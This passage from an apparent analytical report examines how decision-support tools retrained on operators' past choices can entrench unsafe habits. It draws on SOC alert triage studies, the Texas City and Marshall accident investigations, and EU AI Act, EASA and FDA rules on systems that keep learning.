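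The error rate also depends on the denominator. The estimated 860 errors are 0.86% of the closed alerts. But if analysts correctly investigated another 9,140 alerts in the same period, then 10,000 alerts deserved investigation and the tool missed 8.6% of them.

As with seeded-fault tests, 300 clean checks don't rule out errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 1,000 of the 100,000 closures. At Sophos, 2,246 categories account for 99.8% of the alerts. Checking 300 closures in each would take 673,800 audits, equal to more than a third of the alerts AACT closed in six months. A practical programme would group similar categories and check more closures where a missed attack would do the most harm.

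Real attacks are rarer still. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operations center, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a random sample of 300 alerts has about a 3% chance of including any alert linked to an attack.

### When the auditors share the habit

The calculations above assume that the auditors judge each alert correctly. But AACT's auditors are the same kind of people whose decisions it learned from. If they routinely close a type of alert that sometimes signals an attack, they will probably close it in the audit too and count the tool's closure as correct. Checking 50,000 alerts instead of 500 would reduce sampling error but would not correct this bias.

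Analysts rely on habit. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations. The order in which the analysts gathered evidence varied widely. They often recognised common alerts from memory, but they looked up how often an alert had occurred before only once.

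An earlier experiment at the same commercial SOC measured how well analysts recognise attacks. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, replayed recorded attack traffic into the SOC's sensors, without attacking any computers, and mixed the resulting alerts with real ones. Ten newly recruited analysts took part, five of whom followed a structured procedure. The other five worked as usual, with these results on alerts that had a known answer:

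| Analyst without the procedure | Alerts worth escalating, judged correctly | Harmless alerts, judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| 7 | 4 of 8 | 11 of 12 |
| 8 | 8 of 9 | 10 of 11 |
| 9 | 5 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| 10 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 12 |
| Total | 29 of 44 (66%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

The analysts who followed the procedure recognised 39 of the 44 alerts worth escalating, or 89%, and did equally well on the harmless ones.

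If auditors find only 66% of the errors, the 860 in the worked example become about 1,300. This assumes that someone has already removed the alerts that auditors wrongly flagged, which is necessary because the analysts in the table also escalated 3 of 56 harmless alerts. But a second reviewer who sees only the alerts the first auditor flagged can't catch an attack the first auditor missed, so a sample of the approved alerts needs a second review too.

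The structured procedure has a drawback for audits because it includes checking the alert's history, and analysts can treat past dismissals as evidence that the new alert is also a false positive. That is sensible in everyday work, but in an audit it lets the old habit influence the judgement meant to test it. Auditors could instead give a first verdict without seeing the history or the threat score, or knowing that the tool had closed the alert. They could then revise their verdict after checking the history, which may contain a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled security scan.

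Replayed attacks are a better test because, like seeded faults, they have a known right answer. A SOC could count how many the tool closes and how many of those the auditors recover. It would have to keep the test alerts out of both AACT's running counts and the training data. Replays cover only recorded attacks, so they can't show how the tool or the auditors would handle a new one.

Attackers might also exploit a shared habit of dismissing certain alerts. Turcotte and colleagues consider this risk low because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough that analysts closed the resulting alerts, and would more likely try to evade the detectors. Their view is reasonable for deliberate manipulation, but an attacker who happens to trigger a category of alert that analysts already dismiss would benefit from the habit without any preparation.

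### Should some analysts' labels count for more?

Clients report most mislabelled alerts, according to Turcotte and colleagues, so Sophos can usually correct the labels before it next trains the model. The running counts use each label immediately, though, so a mistake can affect live decisions until someone corrects it. Clients receive investigations to review, so they are probably better placed to spot a false alarm than a wrongly closed alert.

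To limit the damage, Turcotte and colleagues propose weighting labels by the analyst's experience. If junior analysts closed ten alerts in a category and a senior analyst investigated one, the unweighted investigation rate would be 1/11, or 9%. Counting the senior analyst's decision three times raises the rate to 3/13, or 23%, which might keep the next alert in the queue.

Little evidence supports weighting analysts by experience. All the analysts in the table were new recruits with similar training, so experience would have given them nearly equal weights. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own SOC. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would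 explain the cases correctly. The study is small and this result concerns explanations, so experience may still help analysts make the right decision.

Moosmann and colleagues' result also weakens the case for relying on operators' recorded reasons, the most visible omission from most logs. When an operator makes a correct decision but explains it wrongly, the explanation can mislead engineers about when the same decision would be right again.

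Weighting analysts by their measured accuracy on replayed attacks would be more direct, but it needs many test cases. Analyst 10's score of 3 out of 8 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The measure should also count attacks separately, because Analyst 10 judged 70% of all the known alerts correctly but missed five of the eight attack alerts.

Turcotte and colleagues also propose giving a label more weight when several analysts have made the same choice. This would reduce the effect of one careless analyst. If five analysts each had an independent one-in-three chance of missing an attack, all five would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if they miss it because of a shared habit, all five could miss it one time in three. AACT also shows analysts how their colleagues treated similar alerts, which may produce some of the agreement. Weighting by agreement would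 then give the most weight to the most entrenched habits. It would be safer to send the categories that analysts treat differently to a senior reviewer.

### Turning analysts' decisions into written rules

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a more recent system, in which a language model studies 100 past alerts and analysts' decisions on them, writes triage rules that people can read, and revises the rules repeatedly. The system accepts a set of rules only if it escalates every one of the 100 alerts that analysts escalated. Among the sets that pass, the system chooses the most accurate, which in practice is the one that closes the most harmless alerts. If no set passes, the system sends all alerts to people.

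Chen and colleagues tested the rules on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using 150 later alerts of each type. For three types, the rules escalated every alert that analysts had escalated. For the fourth, suspicious programs running on the company's computers, the rules escalated 80.7% of the alerts that analysts had escalated, compared with 58.0% for a rival method without the strict requirement.

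Some of the perfect scores are based on very few cases. One set of 100 alerts contained only eight that analysts had escalated, and catching all eight is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 31%. The labels also come from analysts' everyday decisions, so if analysts wrongly dismissed an attack, the test counts the same dismissal by the rules as correct.

REFINE treats disagreements between analysts as differences in standards rather than as errors, and it aims to merge those standards into one for the organisation. Staff can read and edit the merged standard, so a bad rule is easier to find there than a bad habit is in AACT's counts. But merging also removes the disagreement that might have prompted someone to question the rule.

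Engineers check a sample of the alerts that REFINE closes, and if they find even one wrongly closed, REFINE learns again from only the latest records. Chen and colleagues discard older records because standards legitimately change. For instance, an address that once signalled an attack may not need escalation after the company has blocked it. But if analysts have simply become more lenient, discarding the old records also removes the evidence of that change.

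Other systems gather fresh evidence about each alert. *CORTEX* (2025) uses several language-model agents that base their decisions on evidence they retrieve with software tools. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which a system starts from one alert and searches a live security database for supporting evidence. An agent that did well on this test could give auditors a second opinion, but that opinion would be independent of the SOC's habits only if the agent's developers had not trained it on the SOC's past closures.

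## Accident records from Texas City and Marshall in which unsafe practice looked normal

Investigators reconstructed the accidents at the Texas City refinery and on the pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in unusual detail, so we can ask what a model would have learned from the records. Neither operation used a system that learned from operators' choices. The events and counts below come from the investigations, and every statement about a model is an inference.

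### How operators filled the tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators had overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet.

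The start-up procedure required operators to fill the tower until the gauge read 50%, or about 6.5 feet, and then set the outlet valve to automatic so that liquid flowed to storage. In practice, they usually added more liquid and worked the valve by hand. The level tended to swing during start-up, and if it fell too far, flow to the furnace could stop and the furnace could overheat.

CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups, from April 2000 to the day of the accident:

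- In 15 of them the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.
- The level passed the high alarm setting 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total. It passed the low alarm setting nine times, for about five hours.
- Pressure went above its alarm setting in 14 start-ups.
- Only one start-up kept both level and pressure in range.

Managers did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal, and nobody investigated them. The 50% figure was a step in a procedure rather than an operating limit, and BP had never set an upper safe limit for the level in this tower. BP had a computer program that could report departures from safe limits, but nobody had activated that feature.

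On the night before the explosion, the crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The day operator, who could not recall a start-up with a level as low as 50%, closed the outlet valve and resumed pumping. For about three hours liquid went in and little or none came out, while the faulty gauge showed the level falling:

| Time | Gauge reading | Depth shown by the gauge | Actual depth, calculated afterwards |
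|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Ten minutes later the tower overflowed. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m.

### What a model would have learned from the start-ups

An imitation model trained on the start-up records would probably have recommended filling the tower until the gauge read nearly 100%. An anomaly detector trained on the same records would have been most likely to flag the one start-up that stayed in range. Auditing a sample of them would not have helped if the reviewers also thought a full gauge was normal.

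The gauge would have made the model's advice worse. Once the liquid rose above 9 feet, the reading no longer followed the depth, so a slightly overfilled tower and a nearly full one could have the same reading in the log. At 1:04 p.m. the reading was 78%, which would not have prompted a model that had learned to keep it in the high 90s to suggest draining the tower.

The written records were unreliable too. Operators had told a supervisor that a pressure control valve did not work, but the supervisor still signed the start-up checklist to confirm that all the control valves worked. A model that used the checklist as an input would have treated the valve as working.

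Outcome labels would have helped only if engineers had chosen the right outcome. None of the 18 earlier start-ups ended in an explosion, so a label for explosions would have marked them all as successes. In 14 of them, the liquid rose above the gauge's range. Fourteen such start-ups without an explosion are consistent with an explosion rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. Pressure would have been a more informative label, because in two start-ups after the beginning of 2003 it exceeded the setting of the relief valves, which probably opened and released flammable vapour.

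### Seventeen hours of leak alarms at Marshall

In the Marshall accident, the log would have contained a wrong label. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how an oil pipeline called Line 6B burst on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. The Canadian company Enbridge ran the line from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta.

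Staff there blamed the alarms on column separation, a harmless condition that can look like a leak. If the pressure in part of a pipeline falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. When pumping resumes, oil fills the gap first, so for a while more goes in than comes out. A leak causes the same imbalance, but pumping should close a vapour gap and restore the pressure.

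| Time | What the control room saw | What staff concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 to 6:03 p.m. | Pressure alarms at Marshall, then the leak alarm for the largest imbalances | An analyst diagnosed column separation |
| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms, with pressure beyond Marshall at 3 psi or less | They kept pumping to fill the supposed gap |
| 6:35 a.m. | Line shut down | The analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor supported another attempt |
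| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms, with pressure no higher than 4 psi | They told the next shift about column separation |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reported oil in a creek | They closed the valves around the rupture |

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and operators pumped 81% of it into the line during the two restarts. Some staff had doubts, and during the first restart the operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking. A log that stored only the alarm, the diagnosis and the decision would have omitted this remark.

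### How the wrong diagnosis could have entered the training data

Leak alarms clear whenever a line shuts down, because the oil stops flowing. The first alarm cleared within minutes, which could have looked like confirmation that the analyst was right, but "alarm cleared" would have been a false outcome label.

Each alarm during the restarts would have added another record with the same wrong diagnosis. Engineers could have corrected these records once the oil was found, but a tool that updates its counts within minutes, like the security system at Sophos, would have used that evening's wrong diagnosis before the first restart.

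The model's advice would also have depended on which records engineers combined to train it. Column separation was a routine diagnosis across the control room, and one analyst estimated that it accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three leak alarms to it, all since July 2009 and none near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. A model trained on all of Enbridge's lines would have rated the diagnosis as likely, while one trained only on Line 6B might have rated it less likely but would have had just three examples to learn from.

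In 2010, analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or at least 1,100 a year. If one of those calls concerned a rupture, a model that never diagnosed ruptures would still have been right more than 99.9% of the time, so its overall accuracy would not have revealed the weakness. Industry guidance that the NTSB cites advises staff to use past causes as a guide but to evaluate every alarm individually.

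### Why practice moves towards the limit and why nobody objects

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general explanation in 1997. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first, and staff look for easier methods to stay away from the second. Both push work towards the accident boundary. People may not notice when they get close, because backup protections often prevent immediate harm.

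Texas City had both pressures. BP's managers sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, the training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and the day operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The overfilling fits the theory less well, since operators did it largely to protect the furnace. CSB's counts also combine five years of start-ups, so they show that practice had departed from the procedure but not whether it was still changing.

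In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people inside an organisation stop seeing departures from a standard as warnings. Challenger broke up in 1986 after a seal failed in a booster rocket. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, but as shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage, and it became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly believed that they were following the rules. Retraining a decision-support system on operators' recent decisions would automate the same process, because whatever operators had accepted would become the system's standard.

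Enbridge's rules changed in a similar way. In 1991, control-room staff mistook an earlier rupture for column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Enbridge then required staff to shut a line down if they could not explain or resolve abnormal conditions within 10 minutes. In May 2010, it circulated a draft procedure for restarting a line with known column separation. Operators would estimate how long the gap in the oil would take to fill, and the 10 minutes would begin only once that time had passed. On the morning after the Marshall rupture, a shift lead used the draft to allow about 20 minutes, but the line ran for nearly an hour.

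### When a departure from procedure is sensible

People sometimes cannot do a job without departing from the written procedure. CSB cites the psychologist James Reason's term for these departures, "necessary violations". The Texas City procedure did not say how to handle large swings in liquid level. A model trained only on start-ups that followed the procedure would have had almost no data, and might have recommended a setting that put the furnace at risk.

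The draft procedure at Enbridge also had a legitimate use, since staff had once applied it to a line they had deliberately drained into storage tanks. They knew why that line was partly empty, but on Line 6B they only assumed the reason.

| Departure | Reason | What could test the reason | What was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the tower above 50% | Too little liquid could damage the furnace | Assessing the danger of too much liquid as well | Operators knew the first risk but not the second |
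| Longer restart of a drained line | Staff had emptied it | The volume they had drained | The cause of the gap |
| Longer restart of Line 6B | Staff thought it had drained | Oil pumped in against oil received, and pressure | Most of the oil was missing and pressure stayed near zero |

A sensible adaptation has a reason that someone can check, applies only where that reason holds, and keeps the plant within its operating limits. The start-ups show that past success is weak evidence that an adaptation is sensible. BP's policy required a hazard review, called management of change, before anyone revised a start-up procedure, but managers let staff add, remove or skip steps without one.

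Engineers could store the result of such a review with each logged decision and keep unreviewed departures from procedure out of the training data. This would temporarily exclude some good decisions, such as a dispatcher avoiding a worn breaker, so the review has to be quick enough that operators bother to report their reasons.

### Losing 2% of the margin at a time

A safety margin can shrink with each retraining, as the coagulant dose did in the water example, but in steps too small to notice. Suppose that a plant normally keeps a margin of 10 units from an operating limit, and that in each round operators trim the model's recommended margin by 2% before engineers retrain it on the result. After *n* rounds the margin is

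10 × 0.98ⁿ

| Round | Margin | Change since the previous round | Change since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | −2% | −2% |
| 10 | 8.2 | −2% | −18% |
| 20 | 6.7 | −2% | −33% |
| 35 | 4.9 | −2% | −51% |

In every round, the model's recommendation is within about 2% of what operators do, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the change in margins. Ordinary variation between decisions also hides each round's change. If margins have a standard deviation of 1 unit and each round contains 100 decisions, the difference between two rounds' averages has a standard error of 0.14. The first change, 0.2 units, is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, while the total change after ten rounds is 1.8 units, or 13 standard errors.

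As in the hospital simulations, keeping old records limits the damage but slows adaptation to real changes. If engineers retrain on the original log and every round since, all weighted equally, the margin after 35 rounds is 9.2 instead of 4.9.

### Comparing with the approved baseline

In this example, a monitor that alerts when the margin falls by 5% would go off in round 3 if it compared each round with the approved margin, but never if it compared each round with the previous one.

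The baseline should come from an approved design or procedure, because the earliest records may already contain the bad practice. At Texas City, operators had overfilled the tower in most of the recorded start-ups, so the average of those start-ups would have been a poor standard. Approved documents can also be wrong. BP's list of safe limits gave the tower's maximum pressure as 70 psi, although BP had lowered it to 40 in 2003. Engineers therefore need a way to correct the baseline through a review that records the reason and keeps the old value on file, and retraining should never change the baseline automatically.

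Counting how often a plant operates near its limit can reveal drift earlier than tracking the average margin. In the example, if margins are normally distributed, about 1 decision in 1,000 initially has a margin below 7 units. After five rounds, the average has fallen by less than 10%, but 21 decisions in 1,000 have margins below 7 units. After ten rounds, 121 in 1,000 do.

BP had the data to count how often the refinery operated near its limits but paid more attention to injuries. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that its safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the industry has since adopted a standard for process safety indicators, first released in 2010. Some of the indicators are for public reporting, and others are for use within a plant, which would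 suit a count of near-limit operation.

### Measuring how far risk has moved

Denney and Pai (2024) propose a way to turn counts of failed safeguards into an estimate of risk in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They use "practical drift" to mean drift in practice measured against the approved level of risk.

Their method starts with a diagram of how an accident could happen and which barriers should prevent it. Engineers estimate how reliable each barrier is from tests, then update the estimates with results from operation. They recalculate the probability of the accident and divide it by the approved baseline:

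risk ratio = current probability / approved probability

A ratio above 1 means that risk has increased, and a trend line through successive ratios shows how fast.

The worked example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. One barrier, which disengages the camera system when that system fails, worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%). Operators later let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the system, so that planes clear the runway sooner. The barrier then fails in four of ten taxi operations, lowering its combined success rate to 30 out of 42 (71%). The estimate of how often runway markings are obscured also rises. Together these changes increase the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49.

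The usual risk category stays the same, so a report that gave only the category would show no change. If operators also relax a second barrier, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the baseline, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

The method's most useful rule is to keep the original definition of failure after relaxing a barrier. At Marshall, that would have meant counting every restart that ran past 10 minutes without restoring the pressure as a failure, even if the draft procedure allowed it.

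The update can understate a change. The barrier failed in four of ten operations, a success rate of 60%, but the 32 older tests, which date from before anyone relaxed the barrier, raise the estimate to 71%. The example also counts the other six operations as successes for the barrier, while assuming that obscured markings made it necessary only four times. Counting consistently would give a ratio above 1.49. Denney and Pai present their numbers as illustrations, and their software is preliminary, so the method's value in a working control room is still untested.

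### Limits that the model cannot move

A risk ratio helps only if someone acts on it, whereas separate equipment can enforce an operating limit even when nobody is watching the trend. The Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level. The CSB describes written procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard. For towers where overfilling could have severe consequences, it recommends a safety system independent of the normal controls.

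Such a system needs a working sensor of its own. The tower's backup high-level alarm failed on the day of the accident, and a shutdown connected to the same switch would have failed with it. Comparing the flows in and out would have provided another check. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty meter showed 4,100 leaving. Even by those figures, nearly 2,000 barrels had accumulated in three hours.

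A shutdown set to trip at the top of the gauge's range would also have interrupted 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups. BP would then have had to fix the swings in level or knowingly disable the shutdown, and either decision would have been harder to overlook than a gauge reading of 99%.

Limits don't prevent drift that stays within them. As with the simulator checks on grid tools, each decision can pass while the margin shrinks. In the 2% example, equipment set to step in when the margin falls below 3 units first acts in round 60. Limits therefore have to be used with a fixed baseline.

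The wording of a limit matters too. Enbridge's list of leak warnings covered "unexplained" abnormal conditions, so staff who had a familiar explanation for an alarm could decide it wasn't a warning. Another rule used only numbers and required staff to treat the line as leaking if the volumes pumped in and received differed by more than 10%. During the first restart, pumps were sending in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal had received 71,062 gallons in total when the shift lead ordered the shutdown.

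An automatic cut-off after 10 minutes at that rate would have limited the first restart to about 66,000 gallons, roughly a tenth of what the two restarts pumped in. It would also interrupt legitimate restarts of drained lines, so operators would need a way to extend it. Enbridge could require them to enter the drained volume before restarting and to stop the pumps once they had pumped that much back in.

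## What laws and official guidance require of systems that learn in use

The European Union's AI Act is the only law or guidance document relevant to these systems that names both feedback loops and automation bias. Its main duties for infrastructure companies do not apply until December 2027. The other rules mostly deal with physical limits, operator training or software approval, so they apply to operators' logs indirectly.

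EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reproduces the AI Act as first adopted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A grid company that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

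### Which infrastructure the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. For infrastructure, it covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil pipelines, refineries and wastewater treatment are not on the list. The recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so a tool like AACT, which closes security alerts, would probably fall outside the list.

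Whether a grid or water tool is high-risk therefore depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's Omnibus narrowed in July. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency no longer counts, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. For example, a dosing tool is a safety component, even if it is sold to save chemicals, if a wrong dose could leave too little chlorine to disinfect the water.

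Advice is a harder case because an operator can reject it. In experiments on automation bias, however, trained professionals followed wrong advice often enough that a provider cannot count on operators to reject it. This weakens the argument a provider could make that bad advice endangers nobody.

Listed systems that pose no significant risk are also exempt. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the high-risk rules, includes among the qualifying cases a system that performs a preparatory task. Another is a system that detects departures from past decision patterns and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A monitor that flags unusual operator decisions might qualify. It could still do harm where unsafe practice is usual, as at Texas City, because it would flag the safe decisions.

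The Act lists rail and aviation safety laws in a part of Annex I to which most of its provisions do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including the articles on automation bias and feedback loops, into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. A railway dispatching tool or an air traffic advisory tool will have to meet whatever the sector's own rules eventually contain.

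### What providers and deployers must do

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which it describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must also address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures. The article does not specify a test, threshold or interval.

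The rest of Article 15 does not supply one either. The European Commission's *Article 15* states that providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* adds that performance must stay consistent throughout the system's life. A provider could declare how often the tool agrees with operators, but that figure rose in the worked example even though the advice never changed.

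Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) and can disregard or override that output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither providers nor deployers have to measure how often operators follow wrong advice. Awareness is a weak remedy, because practice with deliberately introduced failures reduces automation bias more reliably than warnings do.

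Deman (2026), a Stanford working paper on EU law, lists automation bias and feedback loops under separate headings, as the Act does. In a control room the two are linked, because when an operator accepts bad advice, retraining turns that acceptance into a label. A provider can write a reasonable plan for each article and still have nobody responsible for how accepted advice becomes training data.

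The logging rules leave a similar gap. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for certain biometric systems, so an infrastructure log could lawfully omit the operator's reason for a choice and its result. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum too short for comparing one winter's decisions with the previous winter's.

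Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. A recital gives systems that continue to learn as one reason for this monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Entrenchment causes no such incident until something fails. The 18 earlier start-ups at Texas City, which caused no explosion, would probably not have counted as serious incidents.

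For infrastructure listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system against these requirements, without an outside body. An error that operators had accepted would be detected only if the provider chose to use labels that don't depend on the operators' choices, or if an authority asked for such labels.

### Does periodic retraining count as continuing to learn?

Article 15(4) applies to systems that "continue to learn", a phrase the Act does not define. Suppose a grid company collects dispatchers' decisions for three months, engineers fit a new model offline, and the company installs it after testing. The installed model does not change during use.

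A narrow reading would not count a retrained model as a system that continues to learn. One recital describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and another links adaptiveness to self-learning while in use. On this reading, the retrained model is a new version, and the provider has to consider whether the change needs a fresh assessment.

The broad reading relies on the purpose of Article 15(4), which is to address outputs that influence later inputs. Quarterly retraining on operators' responses creates that influence. It would be odd if a company could avoid the duty by having an engineer start the retraining manually every three months.

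| Tool | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains itself overnight | Continues to learn | Continues to learn |
| Engineers retrain it each quarter | New version each time | Continues to learn |
| Fixed model with running counts of past choices | Probably does not learn | Probably continues to learn |

The design in the last row is the hardest to classify. AACT's counts show that operators' decisions can change a model's output within minutes while its parameters stay fixed. Read literally, the words about outputs influencing future inputs fit this design better than any other, but the word "learn" may not apply to it.

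I find the broad reading more convincing for scheduled retraining, though the text is ambiguous. The duty does not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide between the readings. A careful provider would gain little from the narrow one, because Article 10 separately requires providers to examine training data for biases likely to affect health and safety, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That rule applies however often the model is retrained.

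The word "biased" is also open to dispute. A provider might take it to mean only unfair treatment of people, which would exclude a preference for one busbar over another. Article 10's reference to health and safety suggests a wider meaning.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means either a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements, or a change in the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them.

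The Act therefore lets a provider describe future retraining once and then carry it out repeatedly. The documentation must explain the planned changes and how the system will continue to comply. A useful description would go beyond "We will retrain on recent data" and state which records engineers may use, how they treat decisions operators made after seeing the system's advice, what limits the new model must stay within and which tests it must pass.

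Retraining can also make a water company responsible for a supplier's high-risk system. The company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system, for instance by retraining it, in a way the supplier never assessed, on doses its operators chose. The European Union's Omnibus then requires the original supplier to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

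### Dates, guidelines and standards in December 2026

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's Omnibus postponed them, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities:

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in new rail and aviation rules |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines due on combining the Act with product-safety law |
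| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance due on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so companies can't assume that late standards will bring another extension. A provider that waits for the monitoring guidance will have three months to act on it. The Act also calls for guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them. Those guidelines could settle much of the argument about retraining.

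Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened the wording of this duty, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. A course for dispatchers on automation bias would count towards the duty, but nobody has to check whether the course worked.

Older systems may escape the high-risk duties for years. Apart from the 2030 rule for public authorities, a system in service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as substantively the same as a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply to older systems because they never had a first assessment in which a provider could have planned any retraining. A company unsure whether retraining would bring its system under the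 duties has a reason to leave an old model alone, even when it needs updating.

### EASA's frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the most cautious position on learning in use. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers tools that assist people or work with them as a team, including in air traffic management, but only if their models learn offline and are frozen at approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), building on this work and the AI Act's requirements.

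Under the concept paper, an applicant first defines the system's operating conditions, such as traffic density and airspace layout. The applicant then shows that the data covers those conditions, that the labels are sound, and that the model performs well on test data not used in training. After approval, recorded data supports continuing safety assessment against preset thresholds.

Freezing a model stops controllers' responses from directly changing its parameters. A later version can still learn from those responses, but someone has to justify the change. EU rules already require air traffic providers to assess the safety of planned changes to their operational systems and to notify their authority.

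Whether this process finds an accepted error depends on how the applicant defines correct performance. If the model's task is to predict what controllers do, a bad habit they share becomes part of the specification, and tests count reproducing it as correct. If the specification includes separation distance and new conflicts with other aircraft, the same habit can fail. A data set may also contain every kind of traffic but only one solution to each conflict, so covering the operating conditions does not ensure that it covers the possible actions.

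### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some medical devices to change after approval without a new submission for each change. Congress gave it express authority for this in 2022. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, asks manufacturers for three things:

1. a description of the planned modifications
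2. a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, performance evaluation and release
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls those risks

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes, provided every step follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

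A control-room version might allow quarterly retraining on decisions that dispatchers entered before seeing the system's advice. Engineers would test each retrained model on the same independently reviewed cases. They could release it only if it met limits on line loading, recommended a sufficient variety of actions and performed no worse than the version first approved. Comparing every update with that first version stops small losses from adding up over many updates.

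Such a test also needs enough cases. If a model is right 90% of the time, testing it on 1,000 cases measures its accuracy to within about 1.9 points at 95% confidence. Narrowing that margin to 1 point takes about 3,500 cases. For rare emergencies a company won't have that many real examples, so it would have to use simulator scenarios or accept a wider margin.

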